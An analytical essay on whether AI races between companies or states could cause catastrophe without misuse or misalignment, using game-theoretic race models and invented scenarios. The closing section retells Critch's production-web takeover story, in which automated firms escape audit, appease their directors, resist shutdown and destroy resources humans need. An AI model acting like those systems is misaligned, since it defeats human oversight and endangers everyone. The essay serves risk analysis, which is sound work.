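# Whether an AI race could cause catastrophe with neither misuse nor misalignment

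## What the question asks and how a scenario can be tested

An AI race is competition between companies or states to build or use artificial intelligence (AI) before their rivals do, in which each fears falling behind. People who study how AI could do harm on a very large scale often list such races as a danger, beside terrorists who use AI to make weapons and AI systems that escape human control. It is less clear that a race is a danger in its own right. A terrorist or a runaway system does damage directly, whereas a race may only make it more likely that a hurried company releases the runaway system or guards a dangerous one badly. A race could still cause disaster after people had learned to control AI systems and kept them away from terrorists, but only if it also does harm in some other way.

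In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) treat the AI race as a separate source of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, organizational risks (accidents in the bodies that develop and deploy AI) and rogue AIs (systems that people cannot control). They call its cause "environmental" because it lies in the pressures on the actors rather than in malicious intent or the workings of a machine. If humanity suffers an existential catastrophe, one from which it cannot recover, they think the most likely reason will be that rivals failed to agree to stop racing. But near the end of the paper they describe a company that cuts security spending to keep up with its rivals and lets one of its AI systems leak, which puts it within reach of someone malicious. In that example the race does its damage through misuse, as sceptics suspect races generally do.

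Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, built that suspicion into their classification. They divide risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and put race dynamics on a separate list of "risk amplifiers". They argue that racing lets dangerous capabilities reach bad actors before security is ready, leaves researchers less time to make systems safe, and pushes AI into critical infrastructure before society can adapt. Some of this disagreement is only about how to classify risks. Their systemic risks include mass unemployment and human dependence on AI, which can arise without any system misbehaving and overlap with the risks that Hendrycks and colleagues classify under the AI race. The remaining question is factual, namely whether competition could cause a catastrophe when people mean no harm and their systems work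 as they should.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

In the 2010s, researchers who worried about AI mostly divided its risks into accidents and misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) concentrated on accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems, for instance when their designers specify the wrong objective. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), the social scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that people who divide the subject this way tend to look only at the last step before the harm, at the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved, and miss the structure of the situation, meaning the environment and incentives under which everyone was acting.

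Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent reading, European railway timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped turn a crisis of largely defensive decisions into a general war. The railways ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example shows how such a cause would work more than it proves that one did.

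They also state the point as a counterfactual. People who think in terms of misuse imagine a malicious person with other motives or less access, while those who think in terms of accidents imagine a more careful engineer. They argue that in many situations, changing one such person would leave the risk about the same. Similarly, after an avalanche it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than which skier set it off.

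AI may change the structure. For example, better surveillance could expose a state's hidden nuclear missiles, so that even a defensively minded government feels pressure to escalate first. Structure may also change what people do with AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

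This is good evidence that the two-way division leaves out some causes of harm, but much weaker evidence that those causes can kill millions. The Uber engineers made a poor safety decision under competitive pressure, and one could fairly blame the decision, the pressure or both.

### The terms

Structural risk comes from the incentives and situation actors face, not from one actor's malice or one system's failure. Testing whether it can be catastrophic without malice or faulty machines requires definitions of these terms that do not overlap.

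Misuse is the use of an AI system by someone who intends serious harm to others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, including Dafoe, defines it more narrowly as a user causing harm against the developer's intent. The narrower definition suits a company guarding its product but, unlike the broader one, leaves out a government or developer that deliberately uses its own system to harm others.

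An aligned system tries to do what its operators intend, which includes telling them honestly what consequences it expects. It need not serve anyone else. A misaligned system pursues something its operators do not intend. Misalignment comes in degrees, and the AI researcher Andrew Critch, for example, treats alignment the same way.

Incompetence is an honest mistake by an aligned system or its operator. Shah and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm its developer did not want, and mistakes. In their example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They expect severe harm from such errors to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering works well against errors when there is no adversary.

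Catastrophe here means death on a very large scale, or a permanent loss of people's ability to steer their future. A long depression would not qualify, however many people it hurt, unless it killed on that scale or permanently took away that ability. Grey and Segerie instead use "catastrophic" for harms that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population and still allow recovery. In power concentration, a few people keep control and everyone else loses it. Anyone who predicts a "loss of control" should specify whether they expect this or all people losing control.

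### The removal test

With these terms, one can test a scenario by imagining it without any malicious actors or misaligned systems, but with the competition in place, and asking whether the disaster still happens. In practice, this removal test takes several steps.

1. Describe the scenario in enough detail to identify who acts, which systems they use and what harm follows. Check that the harm amounts to a catastrophe.
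2. Replace every actor who intends serious harm with one who means well.
3. Replace every misaligned system with an aligned one of equal ability.
4. Leave the competition as it was, with the same rivals, stakes, fears, laws and treaties.
5. Follow events forward. If the disaster no longer happens, put the malicious actors and the misaligned systems back one at a time to find out which it needed.
6. If the disaster does still happen, look for honest mistakes and ask whether it would have happened without them. Then take away the competition as well. Competition deserves the blame only if the disaster now disappears.

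The laws in the fourth step matter a good deal. Drug companies compete hard to reach the market, but Grey and Segerie point out that these companies rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators demand extensive testing and companies that neglect it face huge liability. "Competition alone" therefore means competition under whatever rules are in force.

Shah and colleagues use a similar but milder thought experiment to define structural risks. These are harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that could not have been prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. Their test and the removal test can disagree. If a thousand companies run a thousand misaligned systems that together cause a catastrophe, the catastrophe is structural by their definition because fixing any one system would not prevent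 it. It still fails the removal test, because fixing all of them would. If two states are in a race so evenly matched that the danger would pass if either gave way, the resulting disaster can pass the removal test, but it is not structural by their definition because one government could have averted it by changing its mind.

An invented case of that kind shows how much the answer depends on the definitions. Two states, North and South, share a river basin. Each uses AI to run its chemical industry and orders its system to keep output ahead of the other's, since the state with the larger industry will be able to dictate terms to its neighbour. Both systems obey, and both accurately report that if the two industries keep growing, there is a one in ten chance that their waste will poison the basin and kill most of the several hundred million people in it. They also report that the danger will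 pass if either state holds back. Neither government wants anyone to die, but each would rather run the risk than live under the other's terms. Both carry on, and the waste poisons the basin and kills most of its people.

Suppose someone "means well" if they care for their own side, and an AI system "does what its operators intend" if it follows instructions and reports honestly. Then there is nobody to replace in the second step and no system to replace in the third. No one made a mistake either, since the forecast was right and both governments read it. The disaster still happens, and it would not have happened without the rivalry.

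The verdict flips, with no change in the facts, if a well-meaning government must care about everyone. A northern government that valued southern lives as much as northern ones would hold back, because it could spare both populations by giving up its own standing. The government in the story did not hold back, so by this standard it did not mean well. The test therefore replaces it with a government that does, and the people in the basin survive.

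For the present question, it seems right to keep recklessness separate from misuse, though one might object that a government which knowingly gambles with so many lives is already close to malicious. Lawyers distinguish intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect), negligence (a chance the person should have known about) and accident. North and South are reckless. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies society-wide AI risks by who is accountable for them, likewise separates "willful indifference", in which creators allow harm as a side effect of seeking profit or influence, from harm that someone intends. Governments routinely favour their own citizens and firms favour their own shareholders, and stopping terrorists or rogue AI would not change that. If ordinary partiality counted as malice, the test would remove most of what makes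 competitors compete.

The verdict also depends on what "intend" means. The people of North presumably want to be alive in twenty years. A system that served this deeper interest as well as its orders might refuse to expand the industry or press both governments to strike a deal. Someone who reserves the word "aligned" for such a system will call the obedient ones misaligned and blame them for the deaths. The same problem came up when Krueger (2023) discussed *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) with a reader, Steven Byrnes. Byrnes imagined a war in which the generals on each side want their AI to help them win, both AIs do so, and together they kill every human. He saw neither misuse nor unintended AI behaviour in this case. Krueger answered that it would be odd to say the designers had intended that outcome, and that intentions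 are best seen as incomplete specifications.

Krueger is right that the instructions leave the outcome open, but the richer kind of alignment helps less than it seems to. A system devoted only to North's deepest interests may still conclude that North should carry on for as long as South does. It saves the basin only if it can find an agreement that both sides will keep, and that depends on the kind of competition they are in.

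### Two kinds of race

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose, and they have standard models for two kinds of race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, and races only if it lacks that trust. The payoffs below are illustrative, and higher numbers are better.

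| What the two sides do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 4 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a side whose rival restrains itself gets 4 points by racing and 3 by restraint. If the rival races, that side gets 1 point by racing and 0 by restraint. Racing is better by one point either way, so each side races even if it trusts the other to hold back. Both end with 1 point when they could have had 3. Both would prefer an agreement to restrain, but each would gain by breaking it. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would like fails because one of them cannot bind itself to keep it later. A reliable penalty of more than one point for racing would solve it.

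In the assurance game, each side prefers to do what it expects its rival to do (4 against 3 if the rival shows restraint, 1 against 0 if the rival races). If *p* is the probability that the rival shows restraint, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, while racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Restraint is therefore better when *p* is above one half. No penalty is necessary if inspectors or a record of kept promises can raise each side's confidence in the other's restraint past that point.

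Real rivals do not publish their payoffs, but some describe preferences like those in an assurance game. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a US defence policymaker, who thought his country would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and their machine speed put it at a disadvantage. Hendrycks and colleagues tell a story about automated warfare in which military leaders would prefer every country to automate less but do not trust their adversaries to hold back.

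The prisoner's dilemma fits North and South, and it can be used to calculate how much concern for a rival "means well" would have to require for restraint to be the better choice. Suppose a side values each point that goes to its rival at *w* of a point of its own. If the rival restrains, restraint is now worth 3 + 3*w* and racing 4. If the rival races, restraint is worth 4*w* and racing 1 + *w*. In both cases restraint is worth more when *w* is greater than one third. With these payoffs, a side can prefer restraint while still well short of impartial, but a side that cares only a little about its rival will still prefer to race. Outside the model, even goodwill towards everyone would not always prevent a race, since two governments can each sincerely believe that the whole world would be better off under their own leadership.

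Hendrycks and colleagues suppose that leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons if they build them, and a 99 per cent chance of losing a war if they do not. If building the weapons rules out defeat, it is rational to go ahead unless the leaders think extinction is more than 9.9 times as bad as losing. Leaders who see defeat as the end of their nation may well put the ratio below that, though they would put it far higher if they also counted the lives of everyone else on earth.

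The arithmetic explains why decent people might take a terrible risk. But the risk in this example is losing control of the weapons, so the catastrophe requires a misaligned system unless the loss comes from an honest error. In a variant from the same passage, a pathogen accidentally leaks from biological weapons research, so competition alone doesn't cause the catastrophe in either case.

### Causes that combine

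That pattern is the basis of the main objection to the removal test. A disaster may need both competition and misalignment, so that removing either would prevent it, and then it makes little sense to ask which was responsible. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, for example, rival teams skimp on precautions and the winner's AI may then run out of control.

Krueger reaches the same conclusion in arguing against the accident/misuse division. He thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, as with climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he argues, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He says that calling the result an accident makes it sound unpredictable, when the danger was painfully obvious and people did not take it seriously enough, and that calling it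 misuse suggests a supervillain. Several readers replied that people are often blamed for accidents. They have a point about the everyday meaning of the word, but it does not affect his larger claim that the incentives were part of the cause.

Rules for classifying catastrophes can hide such causes completely. Another reader, Rob Bensinger, proposed that if someone tries to become a dictator and fails to align the AI, the case should count as an accident, since it does not matter what people wanted from a system they could not steer. That is sensible for his purpose, but if we applied the same rule to every race that ends with a misaligned system, we would never count competition as a cause.

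In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone conclude that structure is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk. They think it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, though one can ask how important structural causes are for a particular risk. In a later comment under the post, its author went further, saying that when things go wrong, the cause can be malice, incompetence or incentives, and is often a complicated mixture of all three. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, also treats misuse and system failures as interdependent with the structural forces behind them, and Shah and colleagues warn that their four areas of risk overlap.

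An invented example shows why blame for catastrophes cannot be divided into shares for misalignment and the race. Suppose 20 in every 100 hurried companies release a misaligned system that causes a catastrophe, compared with 2 in every 100 unhurried ones. For every 100 hurried companies, aligning every system would prevent all 20 catastrophes, and ending the race would prevent 18. These add up to 38, nearly twice the actual number of catastrophes.

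So even if a scenario fails the removal test, the race may still account for 18 disasters in 20. The objection also leaves a narrower question open, because some disasters might not need the combination. Clarke and Whittlestone mention stories in which firms and armies gradually hand control to AI systems because they cannot otherwise stay competitive, and they note that this can happen without malice or incompetence. But they also call these stories of alignment failure, so the third step of the test, replacing the misaligned systems, must still be applied to them.

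One plausible scenario that passed every step of the test would refute the strict form of the amplifier view, which holds that a race does no harm unless there is misuse or misalignment to amplify. It would not show how likely the scenario was. But governments facing it would have to change the terms of the competition, through treaties, regulation or liability, because they could not rely on better alignment research and tighter security against criminals.

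## Developers who cut safety work to win

In the usual example of an AI race that ends badly, developers skip safety work to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a small mathematical model of such a race. Working through it by hand helps to distinguish the danger caused by the rivalry from the danger caused by the AI.

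In the model, several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as hoped.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, its "enmity", is how much it minds the rival winning safely. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success, so no team in the model is trying to cause harm.

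### How a close rival drags down the leader's safety

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of its nearest follower by *D* (the paper writes Δ). If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below *s* − *D*. It would then win, and its prospects would be worth about *s* − *D*, the chance that its system works. If it stays behind, the leader's system works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. Overtaking therefore pays when

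*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can stay in front only if its safety is no higher than *D*/*e*. It also wants its own system to work, so it takes as many precautions as that limit allows. Its safety is therefore the smaller of *D*/*e* and 1. With a lead of 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Value to the follower of overtaking | Value to the follower of staying behind | Chance of disaster |
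|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 80% |

In all three rows, the follower gains nothing by overtaking. The leader takes full precautions in the first row, but in the other two it has cut them just enough to remove any gain from overtaking.

If the leader in the middle row begins with full precautions, the follower can expect 0.5 if it stays behind and almost 0.8 if it overtakes, so it cuts its precautions. The leader then cuts its own to get back in front, and this continues until the leader's safety has fallen to 0.4. The same team wins as would have won with full precautions, but the leader's prospects have dropped from 1 to 0.4 and the follower's from 0.5 to 0.2. A deal to keep full precautions faces a commitment problem, because the follower would gain by breaking it.

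Even mild enmity can be dangerous, because the risk depends on how large the lead is relative to the enmity. Two teams that barely mind losing to each other (*e* = 0.05) still face a 60 per cent chance of disaster if the lead is only 0.02. In an exact tie, any enmity above zero reduces safety to zero. That last result shouldn't be taken literally, since real developers cannot measure each other so finely or exchange safety for speed at a fixed rate. But it does mean that people with decent motives and a slight preference for their own side can still end up in a dangerous race.

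### What rivals know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know less. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, and it always lowers the risk. For µ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
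|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that having more teams generally increases the danger, and were surprised that having more information does too. A team that knows nothing has to choose precautions that suit an average race, whereas a team that can see a rival close behind knows it has to cut precautions to stay ahead. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

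The finding about information depends on each team making a single choice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a steady pace. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If each firm's newest capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. Visibility therefore makes cheating less attractive in this model, whereas in the 2013 model it only lets a follower see how much safety work it has to cut.

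Fudenberg and Koh also find that what the firms do depends on the size of the risk above the threshold. When that risk is low, they race. When it is high, racing at full speed regardless of what the other firm does is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. In between, both racing and mutual restraint can last, and both firms prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down, much as in an assurance game. In their earlier paper *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where firms cannot restart once they stop, each firm would stop when risk is high if and only if its rival did. If the firms cannot monitor each other well, each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first.

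The low-risk range may be the most troubling for people outside the two firms. In that range, both firms earn more when both race than when both hold back, so they have no reason to want an agreement. They count a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted any of society's losses.

The effect of adding competitors also appears in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. As the number of firms grows, more of the industry's resources go into speed. Past a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained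 in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Their model also suggests a remedy, since a firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its rivals to slow down too. Such a commitment can also reduce the risk in the 2013 model. Suppose the leader in the middle row of the first table commits to full precautions and lets the follower overtake it. The follower can then win with safety just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60 per cent to about 20 per cent. The leader's expected payoff stays at about 0.4, because the follower's victory is worth half as much to it as its own but is now twice as likely to be safe. With other numbers the leader could end up worse off, so this is not a general remedy.

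There is little evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants' unsafe choices followed the state of the race rather than the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reran the game with language models, describes the rules. In each round, a player could choose safe development, which cost money and gained one step, or unsafe development, which gained one and a half steps but raised that player's own risk of a setback. After a hidden number of rounds, the player in front won the prize. The result is consistent with the race models' emphasis on close rivals, but players risked only their own progress, so it is weak evidence of how people would act if they were endangering everyone.

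### An honest AI that offers a risky successor

Armstrong and colleagues assume that an AI-related disaster has some probability, which rises as the winning team takes fewer precautions. They say the purpose of research on precautions is to create an AI with values compatible with people's. Applying the removal test to their model means assuming that alignment always succeeds and doesn't slow a team down. Every team then takes every precaution, and the chance of disaster is zero, regardless of how far ahead the leading team is or how much enmity there is between teams. The teams still race, but the race only determines who wins. The model in its original form therefore supports the sceptics who think a race does harm by making misaligned AI more likely.

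However, it is a lot to assume that alignment will be certain and require no trade-offs. In an online debate, Krueger considered a more modest success, in which today's systems reliably do what their operators intend. Such a system might still offer to build a successor that would win the race for its operators if the successor was aligned. The operators might accept even after the system told them that the chance of alignment was only 90 per cent.

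The model's payoffs suggest that operators could easily accept the offer. If a rival will otherwise win safely, refusing is worth 1 − *e* and accepting is worth 0.9, so the operators accept whenever their enmity, *e*, is above 0.1. If the rival has already taken a similar gamble, its victory has only a 90 per cent chance of being safe, and any enmity leads them to accept. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly predicts that government officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The risk also compounds with repeated gambles. After seven, each with a 90 per cent chance of producing an aligned successor, the chance that every successor was aligned is about 48 per cent.

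Krueger's opponent in the debate expected most of the delay from alignment work to occur only once, and gave an example. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be at any point from three months behind its rival to three months ahead, and spends one extra month on alignment. Its chance of winning falls from a half to a third. If the month's work has an even chance of succeeding, the developer has a one in six chance of winning with an aligned system. The delay is a serious disadvantage, but once the developer has an aligned system that can align its own successors, it need not keep giving up time.

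Krueger expects the burden of safety work to recur, partly because of what he calls assurance. Even if a new system is aligned, trusting it without strong evidence is irresponsible, and he thinks such evidence will remain hard to get. Developers who skip the checks would then keep an advantage over those who run them. Which of them is right depends on whether honest AI simplifies checking faster than new systems complicate it, and nobody has yet shown that it will.

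In either case, the harm in Krueger's example comes through a misaligned system. Every system in use was aligned when the operators made their choice, but the removal test also replaces the successor with an aligned one, which prevents the disaster. The example is still a good reason to doubt that aligning one generation of AI would end the danger from racing.

### Racing towards a technology that is dangerous in itself

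Armstrong and colleagues say their model can describe other technology races, especially those where finishing first brings a large advantage. The same equations can therefore describe a different kind of disaster. Suppose two states use obedient, honest AI systems to speed up research into a new technology with great military value. In this case, *c* stands for research strength, and *s* for precautions such as small trials and long observation before full-scale use. The chance that full-scale use starts something nobody can stop is 1 − *s*.

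With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is again 60 per cent. The governments go ahead for the same reason as the teams in the original model. As with North and South, there is no malicious actor or misaligned system to replace.

It is harder to say whether any real technology fits this description. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). None has been black, which would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and coordinating between states.

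Several of his cases would fail the removal test. If anyone could build a nuclear weapon at home, for example, the danger would come from the few people who wanted to use one. The case closest to the present scenario is a technology with a hidden danger that its inventors set off by accident. Before the first atomic test, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it could not. They were right, but scientists working under military pressure have also miscalculated. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo released about two and a half times the energy its designers expected, because they had overlooked a nuclear reaction in the fuel.

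Castle Bravo was an honest mistake, so a similar error with worldwide effects would count as incompetence, even if the arms race had encouraged it. For competition alone to be responsible, the governments must know roughly how large the risk is and take it anyway. Accurate AI forecasts make that more plausible, because people would knowingly take some of the risks that they now take by accident.

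In a more recent example from biology, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* in December 2024 about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. Such bacteria might evade many of the defences of people, animals and plants, and could spread widely if they escaped. The scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells themselves, recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe.

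The warning about mirror bacteria is evidence that a technology can be dangerous on a very large scale without being intelligent or in malicious hands. It also counts against the race scenario, because the researchers recognised the danger years before anyone could build the organism and argued publicly against building it. This was fairly easy for them to do, since a race needs a prize as well as a hazard, and no government believed that its survival depended on having mirror bacteria first.

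In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study states competing over technologies with shared risks, including accidental escalation of a crisis, which can happen without a misaligned system. In their model, if the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the weaker one is not very capable, the state that is behind does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

A sceptic might also object that AI good enough to speed up dangerous research would speed up the precautions. In the model, precautions that took no time would end the danger here, just as free alignment does in the original version. AI could certainly help with simulations, and it might design better containment. But some precautions consist of waiting to see what happens, as in a long trial, and those are hard to hurry. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan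 and Kapoor argue that the harm to society that experiments on people and organisations can cause puts a hard limit on how fast AI can learn about the world. They expect this limit to slow progress, but in a race it could instead tempt competitors to skip the experiments.

### When competition rewards safety

All these models assume that precautions slow a developer down, but precautions sometimes help it win. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that under sensible regulation, precautions usually help. They acknowledge that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, and list American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. Companies in these industries could avoid paying for the harm that accidents did to workers and customers, and customers could not easily judge which products were safe. Narayanan and Kapoor say the races ended once regulation made companies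 pay for that harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the industry on safety and has done well commercially. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's engineers had disabled an emergency brake before a fatal crash, and the company had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think that poor safety helped cause these failures. They may be right, but they cite very few companies, and Tesla, which they also describe as aggressive, is still competing. Waymo has had safety problems too. Semafor notes that it recalled more than 1,200 vehicles after repeated collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.

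Aviation has a longer record. Narayanan and Kapoor report that regulators have held AI in aircraft to existing safety standards instead of lowering them to encourage its use. Similarly, Will Hunt found in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) that the industry was slow and careful about using AI for safety-critical tasks, with little sign of a race to the bottom.

In both industries, outsiders could punish carelessness. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* warns that without enough regulation and clear standards, self-driving car companies will cut corners to get to market quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor say outside pressure failed in social media. People still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms do, so a company that neglects safety rarely suffers consequences, and regulators have been slow to act. A car or aircraft crash, by contrast, quickly damages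 the manufacturer's reputation.

The reassuring examples are hard to extend to catastrophes. Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study one crash and prevent the next. If a technology's first serious failure kills people on a very large scale, investigators will have had no earlier serious failure to learn from, and liability and lost customers will have little effect on the company afterwards. Smaller accidents might give warning, but only if they happen before a large one.

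Regulators also have to act in time. Narayanan and Kapoor have so far seen no rapid adoption of AI in tasks where errors have serious consequences, but they consider slow regulation a problem even if adoption does not speed up. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their essay, rejects their view that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists.

Competition between states is harder to regulate than competition between companies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries will race to lower their safety standards, because a country that adopts unsafe AI would suffer most of the accidents itself. They compare this with nuclear power, where there was no race like the one to build nuclear weapons. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, and their argument does not apply to hazards that cross borders, because the state taking the risk would suffer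 only part of the harm.

### What is left when the rival is gone

The last step of the removal test is to remove the competition. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with no rival gains nothing from speed, so it takes full precautions and the disaster never happens. This holds whether the hazard is misaligned AI or some other technology.

It is less clear that real developers would slow down if they had no competitors. Under the profit formula that Fudenberg and Koh use, with a constant risk above the threshold, a single firm would still race if the risk were low enough, because its profits grow with its capability and it ignores everyone else's losses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into parts due to discounting (caring less about the future), harm that falls on others, and the contest itself. An impatient or careless monopolist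 could also be dangerous, so competition is responsible only for the extra risk it adds.

The familiar scenario, in which a hurried developer releases an unsafe AI, therefore requires misalignment, which competition makes more likely. In the dangerous-technology version, competition alone could cause a catastrophe, but only if the prize is large, the first failure could be catastrophic, safety testing takes time even with AI's help, and no regulator can restrain all the rivals.

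## Automated companies that crowd people out

Most companies will never build advanced AI, but competition may force nearly all of them to use it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch describes how this competition could end in human extinction without any single person, company or machine causing it. ("Multipolar" means having several powerful actors instead of one.) His main example, the "production web", begins with office software.

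Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival software companies use it to build management assistants that study a client's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can run their staff directly. It soon replaces managers, and sometimes chief executives, in nearly every industry. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind.

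The most automated companies close deals fastest, so they trade more and more with each other. They include firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, and new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. One company develops an engineering assistant that can also upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages, and the companies need nothing from anyone but each other. Each company's goal could loosely be described as maximising production, but its real objectives lie in a large, opaque network of parameters that its developers tuned for good business results in the early days of the software.

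People are delighted at first, because the web sells them many goods at very low prices. But the companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors with no paper trail. Lawyers struggle to show any harm, since antitrust policy looks mainly at consumer welfare and consumers are doing well. Even the companies' directors cannot tell whether the machines are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are too well defended to shut down and people depend on them too heavily. With no reason left to please people, the companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need but machines do not.

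Critch and Russell retold the story in 2023 and explained further why people might not switch the machines off. They compare human dependence on the web to the dependence of some ants on acacia trees. The ants feed on the trees, eventually lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding them. In the best ending they describe, people manage a shutdown, but it causes decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine.

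### Changing who goes first

Critch does not expect events to follow this exact course, but he claims that many other courses would lead to much the same end. He compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one person away from the restaurant may even find it easier to persuade the whole group than that person alone. Critch calls such a process robust because it survives interference, and agent-agnostic because it does not matter who carries out which part.

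He supports the claim with other versions of the story. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. Companies adopt coding assistants, use them to create negotiating software, and only later get management software. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, and regulators demand detailed reports on how each company's business will benefit society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose importance, and governments find they could shut the web down only by fighting a civil war.

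In the fastest version of this scenario, events get out of control in little more than a year. Software organisations first broker deals for a share of the profits, paid in a digital currency. By the end of the first year, one of them is building 100,000 free houses a day, and homeowners who might have pressed for regulation receive free cars and yachts.

In every version, competition rewards companies for removing whatever slows production, eventually including people. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop, which keeps a process on course the way a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. If he is right, aligning a single system or closing a single company would achieve little, because others would take over its role.

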